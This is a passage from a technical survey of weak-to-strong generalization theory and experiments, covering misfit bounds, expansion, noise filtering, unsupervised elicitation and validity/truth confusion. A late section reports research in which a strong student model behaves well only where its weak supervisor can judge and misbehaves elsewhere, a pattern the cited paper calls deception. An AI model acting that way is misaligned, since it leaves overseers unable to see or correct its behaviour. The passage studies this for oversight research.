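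Their experiments show what happens when the assumption fails. With small artificial networks, the gain matched the misfit closely, even in three tests where an added nonlinear step made the student's class non-convex. When they swapped the roles, so that an eight-layer network supervised a two-layer one, the misfit instead matched the student's loss of accuracy. They then kept the original roles but cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The larger network learned worse features than the smaller one, so disagreeing with its supervisor again made it less accurate. In these experiments the misfit indicated how much the student's error changed, but whether the error rose or fell depended on which model had the better features.

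Charikar and colleagues also used the inequality to choose among students trained by different supervisors, picking the student with the smallest value of supervisor's error minus misfit. On one set of molecules, this rule picked the best of eight students, but all eight had true errors above the inequality's maximum (1.07 against 0.90 for the chosen student). On another set, some of the maximums were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. They attributed this to the extra error terms, which were evidently too large to ignore. The rule also requires the supervisor's true error, so an overseer could not apply it without some true answers.

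### Lower error with fewer right answers

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem concerns squared error, not the number of right answers. Suppose the true answer to each of ten questions is "yes", which counts as 1. The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 on nine questions and 0 on the tenth, so it is right on nine. The student must give every question the same probability. Its class is convex and contains the truth, since the student could give every question a probability of 1.

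The student's closest possible fit to the weak labels is their average, 0.459. Its squared error is 0.293, which is lower than the supervisor's 0.316 by exactly the misfit, 0.023. But because 0.459 is below one half, the student answers "no" to every question, and accuracy falls from the supervisor's 90% to zero. The student is wrong on all nine questions where it disagrees with the supervisor, and it copies the supervisor's error on the tenth.

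No real student is this limited, but the example shows that the theorem doesn't guarantee the student is right on most of the questions where it disagrees with its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues write that in their setting any misfit is "in the correct direction", which is true in the sense that the student's predictions move closer to the truth on average.

### Cross-entropy and average supervisors

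Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to classification. They used Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes squared distance. To define one, take a convex curve, draw its tangent at y, and measure how far the curve rises above that tangent at x. For the curve x², the gap is (x − y)². For the curve p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities:

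KL(p‖u) = p log(p/u) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − u))

The projection argument works for the whole family. If p is the student's probability and u the weak label, the result for cross-entropy, averaged over questions, is

student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − KL(p‖u)

Here both cross-entropies measure error against the truth. The proof still assumes that the student's class is convex and contains the truth.

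One difference between the training the theorem describes and naive finetuning is the order of the terms in the KL divergence. Naive finetuning minimizes KL(u‖p), where u is the weak label and p is the student's prediction, whereas the theorem needs the student to minimize KL(p‖u). If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.01 and the student gives it 0.4, KL(p‖u) is 1.18 and KL(u‖p) is 0.46. The theorem's version therefore penalizes the student more for contradicting a confident label.

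The second difference comes from convexity, because the average of two logistic classifiers (the standard final layer for yes/no questions) is usually not a logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore let the student average the outputs of k such layers, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as k grows. With k around 100, the misfit predicted the gain well on text and image datasets.

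This training does not solve the ten-question problem. If the tenth weak label is 0.01 instead of 0, the training lowers cross-entropy from 1.07 to 0.93 but again leaves the student with no right answers.

Xu and colleagues, who proposed the CACE loss, proved a version without convexity or realizability. They average over many possible training runs of both models, and they get

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + residual

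The residual is the student's distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from an average supervisor. This average combines the predictions of all the supervisors that could have led to this student, weighted by how likely each was. If the student matches the average, the residual is zero and the student improves by the full misfit.

An example with averaging shows why this works. Suppose the true answer is 3 and three equally likely supervisors would say 4, 6 and 8. Their squared errors are 1, 9 and 25, with a mean of about 11.7. A student that answers 6, the supervisors' average, has a squared error of 9. The reduction of about 2.7 exactly equals the student's average misfit with the supervisors. Averaging removes the variation between supervisors but not their shared tendency to guess too high.

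If only one supervisor was possible, the average supervisor is that supervisor, and the inequality can be too loose to help. In the plane example with the truth at (0, 0), the upper bound on the student's error is 25 − 16 + 24 = 33, although the actual error is 9. With the truth at (3, 4), the bound is 0 − 16 + 32 = 16, which equals the actual error. Neither bound guarantees improvement, because both are larger than the supervisor's own error, which is 25 in the first case and 0 in the second.

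An overseer could in principle estimate the distance to the average supervisor without knowing the truth, by training many supervisors and students. Xu and colleagues say that the average generally can't be computed in practice and suggest using a small group of supervisors instead. In one regression example, they prove that as the student gets larger, it approaches the average supervisor, while the misfit stays above zero. A group of human supervisors could serve the same purpose, but only for errors on which they differ.

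### Adding the confidence loss

The first two misfit theorems assume that the student fits the weak labels as closely as its class allows. The auxiliary confidence loss instead trains the student on a mixture of those labels and its own hardened answers, and the ten-question example shows that the theorems' guarantee can fail under this loss.

The naive student settled at 0.459. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, its hardened answer is always "no". If the student's own answers have a weight of one half, the average target is 0.23, so the student settles there. Its squared error rises from 0.293 to 0.594, far above the supervisor's 0.316, and the misfit rises from 0.023 to 0.076. The class is still convex and still contains the truth, but more disagreement now comes with more error.

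The example is not an entirely fair test of the original method, because Burns and colleagues used balanced data and a moving threshold, but it still shows that the misfit theorems do not carry over automatically. Charikar and colleagues discuss auxiliary losses only informally, suggesting that a result for classification would need extra terms in the training objective.

The inequality of Xu and colleagues holds for a student trained with the confidence loss, because its proof compares the two models' predictions and doesn't depend on how the student was trained. But it guarantees improvement only when the residual is smaller than the misfit, and no theorem shows that the confidence loss keeps the residual small.

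### Neighbors with correct labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) bounds the share of wrong answers directly, so its results avoid the ten-question problem. It separates two effects, pseudolabel correction and coverage expansion. Pseudolabel correction occurs when the student is more accurate than the weak labels on the kind of examples the supervisor labeled. Coverage expansion occurs when the student also does well on the kind of examples the supervisor declined to label.

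The main example is a very crude supervisor that labels a movie review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can match this rule perfectly by looking at the same two words. It then copies every mistake and can only guess on the unlabeled reviews.

A student that responds to meaning has more trouble copying its supervisor's mistakes. For example, the supervisor might mislabel a negative review that calls a film "an incredible waste of time" as positive, but correctly label a paraphrase that says "a horrible waste of time". If the student gives both versions the same label, it cannot copy the mistake without getting the paraphrase wrong. When most mislabeled reviews have correctly labeled paraphrases, fitting the correct labels forces the student to contradict the wrong ones.

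To turn this into a theorem, Lang and colleagues define each example's neighbors, here its paraphrases. A student is robust at an example if it gives all the neighbors the same answer. They also require expansion between the correctly and incorrectly labeled examples of each true class. This condition applies to every sufficiently large set of correctly labeled examples on which some possible student is both right and robust. The fraction of mislabeled examples with a neighbor in the set must be more than c times the fraction of correctly labeled examples that are in the set.

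Suppose there are 1,000 truly negative reviews, and the supervisor mislabels 200 of them. The student is right and robust on 720 of the other 800, or 90%. If c is 0.9, at least 81% of the mislabeled reviews, or 162, have a neighbor among those 720. The student must answer these 162 correctly, because it gives the neighbors of those 720 reviews the same answer. It therefore gets at least 882 reviews right, while the supervisor gets 800. It corrects at least 162 of the supervisor's errors and makes at most 80 new ones.

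The theorem itself uses the disagreement rate. Let e be the supervisor's error rate on one true class and D the student's disagreement with the weak labels there. For a student that is robust everywhere and does not disagree too often,

student's error rate ≤ D + e(1 − 1.5c)

More disagreement raises the limit on the student's error in the expansion theorem but lowers it in the misfit inequality. This is because the two results make different assumptions. The misfit inequality assumes that training has removed all the disagreement it can, leaving only the part of the supervisor's error that the student's model class cannot represent. In the expansion theorem, the neighbors already force the student to correct many of the wrong labels, so a student that disagrees more than necessary is probably adding errors. An overseer who sees disagreement rise therefore needs to know which assumptions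 hold, because the two theorems support opposite conclusions.

The experiment used reviews from IMDb and a student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| True class | Measured c | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Limit on student's error | Student's actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
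| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The limits come from a slightly tighter version of the theorem. They correctly predicted that the student would improve on the negative reviews. They gave no such guarantee for the positive reviews, where the student got slightly worse. On reviews without weak labels, the student's error was 16% for the negative ones and 29% for the positive ones, both well below chance. These results are encouraging for the theory, but they come from one dataset and one very simple supervisor.

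Lang and colleagues prove that expansion can be checked from a finite sample, which earlier work of this kind had not shown. But the sample needs true labels, because the definition separates examples by true class and by whether the supervisor was right. The check also requires neighbors, which they generated with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. Finding the set that expands least is computationally intractable, so they retrained the student on random samples and took the lowest value they found, though the real c could be lower. They offer the check as evidence for their assumptions, not as a tool for overseers.

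Without ground truth, an overseer could test robustness by paraphrasing questions and comparing the student's answers. The student doesn't have to be perfectly robust, because Lang and colleagues extend their results to students that give the same answer on most neighbors of most examples, though this requires a stricter expansion condition. However, the overseer could not test whether the neighbors of a mislabeled example have correct labels. When a word-counting rule mislabels a question, it may label a paraphrase correctly, but a person who believes a medical myth will give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. Those mistakes have no correctly labeled neighbors, so the theorem doesn't protect the student from copying them.

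These bounds cover any student that meets the conditions, including one trained with the confidence loss, but they do not show that the loss helps a student meet those conditions. A student can be highly confident and still change its answer when someone rewords the question. The theory instead suggests fitting the weak labels while keeping the student's answers as consistent as possible across neighbors.

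### Filtering the supervisor's noise

Three papers from 2026 study students that improve because they cannot learn everything in the weak labels. In a simplified example of the mechanism, the true function depends on four features that contribute 9, 3, 0.5 and 0.5 to its total strength. The supervisor has learned all four, but noise adds 1 to its squared error for each feature, for a total of 4. The student learns the supervisor's version of the features one at a time, starting with the strongest.

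| Features learned | Signal missed | Noise copied | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The student beats its supervisor only if it learns two or three of the four features. If it learns fewer, it misses too much of the signal, and if it learns all four, it copies the supervisor exactly. The papers differ in what stops the student from learning everything.

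*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that limiting the number of weak labels can let a student beat its supervisor. Both are linear models with the same features and training rule, and both train until they fit their labels exactly, so the improvement doesn't come from a larger student or early stopping. When there are fewer labels than features, many solutions fit the labels, and the rule picks the one with the smallest weights. As a result, the student cannot reproduce the supervisor. It can beat the supervisor when the number of labels is in an intermediate range, because too few labels provide too little signal and too many pass on the noise.

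The range of label counts in which the student improves depends on the noise and on how quickly the features' importance falls off. It can be one interval, two intervals, or every number of labels below the number of features. Zeinalpour and Najafi also studied a student with more features than its supervisor. In some conditions, this student again improves only within a limited range of label counts. In others, it improves once it is large enough, and then more labels help. How much of the supervisor's error the student filters out depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or features.

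This contradicts the usual expectation that more data is safer. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding more teacher-labeled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much more capable. That result fits the upper end of Zeinalpour and Najafi's range, though the study did not test their explanation.

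*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also studies linear regression, but its student trains by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. This method learns some directions in the data quickly and others slowly, so the student can pick up the main signal while damping the noise left by the supervisor's training. The error bound has a separate term for mismatches between the models' features and the truth, which this filtering does not remove. If the supervisor is wrong because it lacks a relevant feature, its error is not the kind of noise that the filtering damps. Wu and colleagues defend using a linear model by citing earlier work in which finetuning a language model behaved approximately like regression on fixed features.

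*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a student limited by its training time. The supervisor is a small network with random neurons, trained on perfect labels, so all its error comes from its size. The student is an infinitely wide network of the same type. If training stops at the right moment, the student's error can shrink to roughly the square of the supervisor's. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error near 0.01. No stopping time can do better than the square, and if training never stops, the student's error returns to 0.1.

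The right time to stop training depends on the supervisor's error and on how complex the true function is, neither of which an overseer would know. If the function has both simple and complex parts, they may need different stopping times, which can reduce the improvement. Oliveira and Paquette derive these results from approximate formulas, which closely matched their simulations but which they have not proved for the networks themselves.

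None of the three analyses covers the confidence loss. They all concern numerical answers and squared loss, so the student has no hardened prediction to reinforce. An overseer could control the number of labels, the size of the student and the training time, but could not find the helpful range without knowing how much of the labels is signal rather than noise. Training several supervisors on different data would give an estimate of the noise, but it would miss any error they all share, which is the kind that students copied in the synthetic experiments.

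### A Bayesian learner

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and shifts its belief towards those that predict the data best. According to a Bayesian analysis from November 2025, a strong learner need not end up imitating its supervisor, because it may have each of the supervisor's hypotheses without having the supervisor's particular mixture of them. Suppose a supervisor writes polite answers nine times out of ten and rude ones otherwise. A student whose only hypotheses are "usually polite" and "usually rude" will settle on "usually polite" and treat the rude answers as mistakes.

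This protection disappears once the student has a hypothesis that fits the supervisor's labels better than the true rule does. Suppose the student allows for a 5% chance of a slip in any label and is choosing between the true rule and the supervisor's rule, which includes a habitual mistake on 10% of questions. Labels on which the rules agree do not change the odds, but each mistaken label multiplies the odds in favor of the supervisor's rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Even if the odds start at a million to one in favor of the true rule, five mistaken labels are enough to reverse them, and the student will see that many in about 50 questions.

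The proposed remedy is to treat each weak label as weaker evidence. If a mistaken label only doubles the odds against the true rule, the reversal still happens, but after 20 mistaken labels instead of five. The proposal therefore also limits the labels' total influence by giving later ones less and less weight. If together they can shift the odds by a factor of at most 1,000, the student in the example will always favor the true rule by at least a thousand to one.

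The limit restricts the influence of correct labels as much as incorrect ones. A student that starts out favoring the wrong rule by a million to one would keep it, no matter how much good evidence the supervisor provided. Someone has to decide in advance how much the supervisor's labels should count, and can't work that out from the labels themselves. The proposal is also informal and includes no experiments.

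It does not cover the confidence loss, which reduces the weight of each weak label but sets no limit on their total influence. At the highest setting that Burns and colleagues used, the weak label keeps a quarter of its weight, and the other three quarters goes to the student's own answer, whichever rule that answer follows. In the odds calculation, this would reduce the factor of 19 to about 2.1, and the student would switch to the supervisor's rule after 19 mistaken labels instead of five.

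## When the student's confident answer is its own mistake

Some new errors come from the supervisor, as when a student turns the supervisor's occasional bad habit into a fixed rule. Others come from the student or the training method, and any method that preserves the student's own answers will preserve these errors too.

### False beliefs from pretraining

A model that learns from human text learns popular errors along with the facts. For example, the saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice appears often in human text, so a large student model may rate it true. A small supervisor may label it false only because most statements containing "never" were false in its training set. The student then contradicts a label that is correct, though for a poor reason.

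Naive finetuning on weak labels is unlikely to remove a belief like this, because perhaps only one label in the whole set concerns lightning and the others carry almost no information about it. The auxiliary confidence loss would make the student more likely to keep the belief.

The results of Goel and colleagues are consistent with this. When a strong model trained on true answers was wrong and the supervisor was right, students trained on weak labels usually made the same mistake as the strong model. But the results don't show how many of these mistakes were misconceptions. And on the datasets where larger models did worse even with ground truth labels, a larger model's answer is a poor reason to overrule a smaller model.

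A model will not necessarily adopt a popular error, since its training text may also contain the correction. Wen and colleagues tested unsupervised elicitation on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Pretrained Llama models often did no better than chance when asked directly, but the 70-billion-parameter model reached 91% after training on labels it had generated itself, so it could evidently tell many misconceptions from facts. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that part of this score may come from a leak in the dataset, and that such methods may fail where a human belief is prominent, consistent and wrong.

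### Validity and truth

A student can also get a question wrong by answering a different one. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises or conclusion are true. Suppose the supervisor labels arguments as valid or invalid, but the student sorts them by whether the conclusion is true. The syllogisms below come from *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025).

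| Premises | Conclusion | Correct label | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labradors are canines. All labradors are dogs. | Some dogs are canines. | valid | valid |
| All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. | Some dogs are cats. | valid | invalid |
| No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. | Some dogs are canines. | invalid | valid |
| All dogs are labradors. Some labradors are not canines. | No dogs are canines. | invalid | invalid |

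The student gets the second and third arguments wrong without appearing to guess. It is confident because "some dogs are canines" is obviously true, and it is consistent because rewording the premises does not change whether the conclusion is true. Replacing "cats" with "animals" in the second argument would expose the mistake. The argument would still be valid, but its conclusion would become true and the student would change its answer. Only an overseer who already knows that validity depends on form would think to try this.

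Suppose the student is given 1,000 arguments. In 800 of them truth and validity coincide, as in the first and last rows, and in the other 200 they conflict. The supervisor is right on 80% of each group.

| | Coincide (800) | Conflict (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 0 |
| Corrections | 160 | 0 |
| New errors | 0 | 160 |
| Copied errors | 0 | 40 |

The student is right on 800 arguments, as many as its supervisor, so its PGR is zero. Half of its 320 disagreements with the supervisor are corrections, but among the arguments where truth and validity conflict, every disagreement is a new error. An overseer who checked the student only on ordinary arguments with sensible conclusions would find it right every time.

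Sorting the arguments by validity, the correct rule, matches 800 of the weak labels, while sorting by the truth of the conclusion matches only 680. With enough naive finetuning, a student that can represent validity should therefore move towards it. Any weight on the student's own answers weakens the push towards validity. If the training set contained no arguments on which the two rules disagree, both would fit the labels equally well, and training would not move the student towards validity.

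Burns and colleagues list three properties of the desired generalization that researchers might be able to measure without ground truth. It should disagree with the supervisor where the supervisor is wrong, be "natural" or "salient" to the model, and be consistent. The student's mistaken rule does well on all three, because it contradicts 160 of the supervisor's 200 wrong labels, is based on something the model represents strongly, and gives stable answers.

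### How far real models make this mistake

Bertolazzi and colleagues built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises and tested ten language models on a held-out subset. The models were prompted without any training on weak labels, so the results show the tendency a student might have before weak supervision. The figures are percent accuracies for models that answered immediately and for models that first wrote out their reasoning.

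| Argument | Qwen2.5-32B, immediate | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, immediate | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

Both models do better than chance on the conflicting arguments, so neither simply substitutes truth for validity. But the effect is large enough to matter for a student. Suppose a supervisor with 80% accuracy labeled equal numbers of each type, and its errors were unrelated to Qwen2.5-32B's. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately and disagreed with the supervisor, it would be right 96% of the time where truth and validity coincide, but only 31% of the time where they conflict.

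Most of the effect disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning, so they can judge validity, and the confusion arises mainly when they answer immediately. The original weak-to-strong experiments also used immediate answers on language tasks, where Burns and colleagues replaced the student's final layer with a classifier that outputs an answer directly.

The confusion is also visible in the models' activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues took a model's average activations when it answered "valid" and subtracted the average when it answered "invalid". They did the same for "true" and "false". The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two control concepts, the similarity stayed between −0.17 and 0.13. Pushing the activations along the truth direction could flip the model's answer about validity, and models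 with more similar directions tended to confuse validity and truth more.

Bertolazzi and colleagues conjecture that the cause is the training text, in which valid arguments usually have true premises and therefore true conclusions. They also tried to correct the problem by adding a vector to the activations to separate the two tasks. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the accuracy gap between arguments where truth and validity coincide and those where they conflict from about 35 points to 7. Overall accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%, so the model must have got worse on the arguments where they coincide.

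*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) reports that people, like models, tend to call an argument valid when they find its conclusion believable, and that most of them are more sensitive to logic when the conclusion is unbelievable. Qwen3-14B shows the opposite pattern, mostly judging invalid arguments with true conclusions correctly but rejecting many valid arguments with false ones. If human supervisors share a student's bias, the student copies their errors, and those errors never show up as disagreements.

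The same substitution happens with other concepts. When Canavan and colleagues added a professor's opinion to the prompt, backing one of two mathematics solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution mostly lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion had the largest effect because it is the most prominent of these features to the model.

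On comments from a news site, nearly all the methods tracked toxicity about as closely as they tracked sexual explicitness, or more closely, even when the prompt clearly asked about explicitness.

### Training on one's own mistakes

The student may also start out leaning slightly towards the wrong answer and end up certain of it. This is a known danger of pseudo-labelling, the method from which the confidence loss borrows its hardened answers. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego et al., 2019) showed that a model trained with naive pseudo-labelling overfits to its own incorrect labels, an effect known as confirmation bias.

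Suppose 100 questions all depend on one point of tax law. At first the student is unsure and answers 55 of them wrongly. Training it on its own answers favors the wrong reading of the law, because that reading fits most of them. In the next round the student may get 70 wrong, and eventually all 100, growing more confident each time. If it had started with 45 wrong answers, the same process could have led it to a perfect score with equally high confidence.

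*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) reports that the accuracy of pseudo-labels early in training affects how severe the bias becomes, and that the problem is worse when there are fewer true labels. Adding pseudo-labels from another source worked better early in training than late.

Arazo and colleagues found two effective remedies in image classification. One was mixup, which trains on blends of two examples and their labels. The other was to keep a minimum number of examples with true labels in every batch. Weak-to-strong training has no true labels, and weak labels can replace them only where the weak labels are correct.

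Language models can collapse in this way too. Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on the models' own labels, generating new labels between updates. On larger training sets, some runs fell to about 50–55% accuracy, barely above chance, within one or two passes through the data. Generating the labels once and keeping them fixed prevented the collapse, though for one of the methods it gave worse results on small datasets.

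Like the unstable version, the confidence loss recalculates the student's hardened answer at every update. But it never drops the weak labels entirely, which probably explains why Burns and colleagues could use it without a general collapse. The weak labels constrain the student least on questions where they are close to random, and there a slight early preference for one answer could still determine the student's final answer.

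### Wrong proportions

The confidence loss can also flip correct answers through its threshold. Setting the threshold to split the answers in half suits only balanced data. For other data, Burns and colleagues recommend taking the proportions from the weak supervisor's predictions, but any error in those proportions then carries over to the threshold.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 computer scripts are malicious, and the supervisor flags 200 scripts, including 40 of the malicious ones. A threshold based on the supervisor's predictions hardens the student's top 200 scripts to "malicious". Even if the student ranks every malicious script above every safe one, 150 safe scripts are hardened to "malicious". The supervisor labeled 790 of the 950 safe scripts correctly, so if its false alarms are unrelated to the student's ranking, about 125 of those 150 had correct labels. The loss would push the student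 to contradict those labels. With the half-and-half threshold, 450 safe scripts would be hardened to "malicious".

Canavan and colleagues tested a similar task with methods that do not use weak labels. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands, either safe or an attempt to download and run malware. They measured how often each method ranked a malicious sequence above a safe one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method that used those examples exceeded 75%. A probe trained only on true labels from an unrelated easy task reached 87% on the larger of two models and 67% on the smaller.

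An imbalance between correct and incorrect training examples did not always hurt performance. On mathematics solutions, two of the unsupervised methods did worse when every example was correct, as expected, but about as well as usual or better when every example was incorrect, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. An overseer therefore can't predict the damage from the proportions alone.

### Labels that only have to cohere

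Unsupervised elicitation takes trust in the model's own answers to its limit by dropping the supervisor. The method of Wen and colleagues, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that fit together. It scores a labeled set as

score = α × mutual predictability − number of inconsistencies

Mutual predictability is high when the pretrained model can predict each label given all the others. An inconsistency is a pair of labels that cannot both hold, such as "response A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without the inconsistency term, giving every example the same label could score well. The α here is a weight unrelated to the α in the confidence loss.

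The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. Repair any inconsistencies by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score improves. If not, keep it only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.

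Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims about whether honesty is more harmless than lying and whether writing correct code is more harmless than hacking its tests. Logic requires only that the model pick one side of each comparison. Judging lying and hacking more harmless would be just as consistent as choosing honesty and correct code. The model's existing idea of "harmless" makes it more likely to choose honesty and correct code.

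Models trained on these labels did nearly as well as models trained on true labels. The table gives accuracies in percent and includes contrast-consistent search (CCS), an earlier unsupervised method that looks for a direction in the activations separating statements from their negations.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (true labels) |
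| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (true labels) |
| Chat responses (Alpaca) | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human labels) |

They also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model scored the resulting assistant about as highly as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and code.

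These results support the hope that strong models already have the right concepts. But Shrivastava and colleagues found that much simpler methods came close to them on most tasks. Even putting examples with random labels in the prompt raised accuracy by about 10 points on the mathematics task and 13 on TruthfulQA, so part of the gain comes from showing the model what kind of answer to give. With more than ten times as much data, training on true labels gained about another 10 points, while the simple methods mostly didn't improve.

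They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code. In one attempt on chat responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46%. Without true answers, nobody would have known to stop at 75%.

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method, ICM, fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than random guessing, because coherence could not reveal a preference that only the researchers knew.

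The poem test shows what happens when the desired concept is missing from the model's idea of the task. The validity example is more dangerous because the model has a strong but wrong concept. Labels based on whether each conclusion is true would be highly predictable and free of contradictions, so ICM could prefer them to the correct labels.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) supports this reading from theory. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviors, and uses it to keep a model from overfitting to a limited set of supervised labels. Under its theorem, self-improvement succeeds when the model's prior is a good approximation to the process that generated the data. A language model's prior is the pretrained model itself, so the theorem assumes that the pretrained model approximates that process well, which is what an overseer would most like to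 check.

### When the label expresses a preference

Some questions have no correct answer independent of what someone wants. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, hoping for decisive scores on the mathematics and undecided scores on the opinions. Their measure is 50% when both kinds of question get the same distribution of scores, and close to 100% when only the mathematics gets decisive scores. None of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60%. One method, which repeatedly reused the model's own answers as examples, ended up marking every politically liberal answer as correct.

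The argument for trusting a strong student is weakest on questions about what the supervisor wants. The student's greater knowledge is a reason to trust it on physics, but not on which poems the supervisor likes, how much risk the supervisor will accept, or which of two honest answers the supervisor would find more useful. The supervisor's label is evidence of those preferences, and the student's contrary view may only reflect a different taste.

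Suppose the supervisor wants the poem about the sun in each of 100 pairs but carelessly mislabels 20 of them. A student that judges by general quality picks the sun poem half the time. If its choices are unrelated to the supervisor's mistakes, it corrects 10 of the wrong labels but also disagrees with 40 of the correct ones. It is therefore right in only a fifth of its disagreements, and becoming a better judge of poetry would not raise that share.

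The reply is that a capable student can work out the intent behind noisy labels. Suppose the student considers two rules, that the supervisor wants good poems or that it wants sun poems, and assumes that the labels follow the correct rule 80% of the time. If the two rules give different answers on 20 pairs, and 16 labels match the sun rule while 4 match the quality rule, the evidence favors the sun rule by 4¹² to 1, or about 17 million to 1. The student can then also correct the careless labels, and its disagreements with the supervisor will be right every time.

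So greater capability can help with preferences, but only if the student uses it to understand the labels. A student that relies on its own taste too early will treat the 16 labels as mistakes. Burns and colleagues wanted the confidence loss to teach the student the supervisor's intent without its errors, but the loss reinforces the student's current answer whether that answer reflects the supervisor's intent or the student's own taste.

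ICM's advantage over human labels on the chat responses suggests that the model had a fair idea of what most people prefer. This result does not show that a model can learn an unusual preference, or one on which the supervisor differs from the majority for good reason.

Burns and colleagues also tried putting weakly labeled examples in the student's prompt. For the largest students, this worked at least as well as naive finetuning, but accuracy was lower than with correctly labeled examples, so the supervisor's mistakes still affected the students' answers.

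Burns and colleagues list as an open question why reward modeling, where the labels are human preferences, went so much worse than the language tasks. One clue is that finetuning on the unlabeled conversations raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points. They had expected a gain if the finetuning made the task more prominent in the model's representations. A student can also learn the wrong lesson, as happened with the flawed biographies of famous women. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to check whether a model interprets its instructions as they intended.

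### Good behavior only where the supervisor can judge

A student can make all these errors while doing its best at the task as it understands it. *Super(ficial)-alignment* raises the possibility that a strong student behaves well on cases its weak supervisor understands and badly on cases the supervisor does not. The paper studied training with conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, where doing worse on one can earn a higher reward on the other. It found this pattern, which became stronger as the capability gap between the two models grew.

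The paper calls this deception, but the pattern does not require a plan to deceive. If the weak labels penalize harmful answers only where the supervisor recognizes the harm, while the competing goal rewards them everywhere, ordinary training would push the student to misbehave where the supervisor is ignorant. With or without intent, an overseer who tests the student on familiar cases will see it behave well and will learn little about how it behaves on unfamiliar ones.

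It also makes a student's disagreements harder to interpret. When goals conflict, the student may know the right answer and still give another one, so contradicting its supervisor may not reflect better knowledge, as people usually hope it does. Even good evidence that the student has the relevant knowledge would not settle whether its answer is right. Canavan and colleagues did not test models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, but their methods failed even without such interference.

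## Judging disagreements without any true answers

The same labels and predictions can occur whether the student or the supervisor is right, so an overseer without true answers needs a further assumption to judge between them. The available evidence is the student's confidence, agreement between repeated training runs, agreement with other models, and logical consistency. Each of these needs its own assumption to link it to the truth.

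### Confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. On two-answer questions, if a student were calibrated on its disagreements with the supervisor, its average confidence in its answers to those questions would equal q, the share of disagreements that are corrections. An overseer could keep only the disagreements where the student is most confident.

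A student can be calibrated over all questions and still be overconfident when it disagrees with its supervisor. Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. It agrees with its supervisor on 800 of them and is right on 768 of those, or 96%. On the 200 where they disagree, it is right only 132 times, or 66%, so its confidence on those questions is 24 points too high.

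Naive finetuning calibrates the student to the weak labels, so the student's confidence predicts how often the supervisor would give the same answer rather than how often that answer is true.

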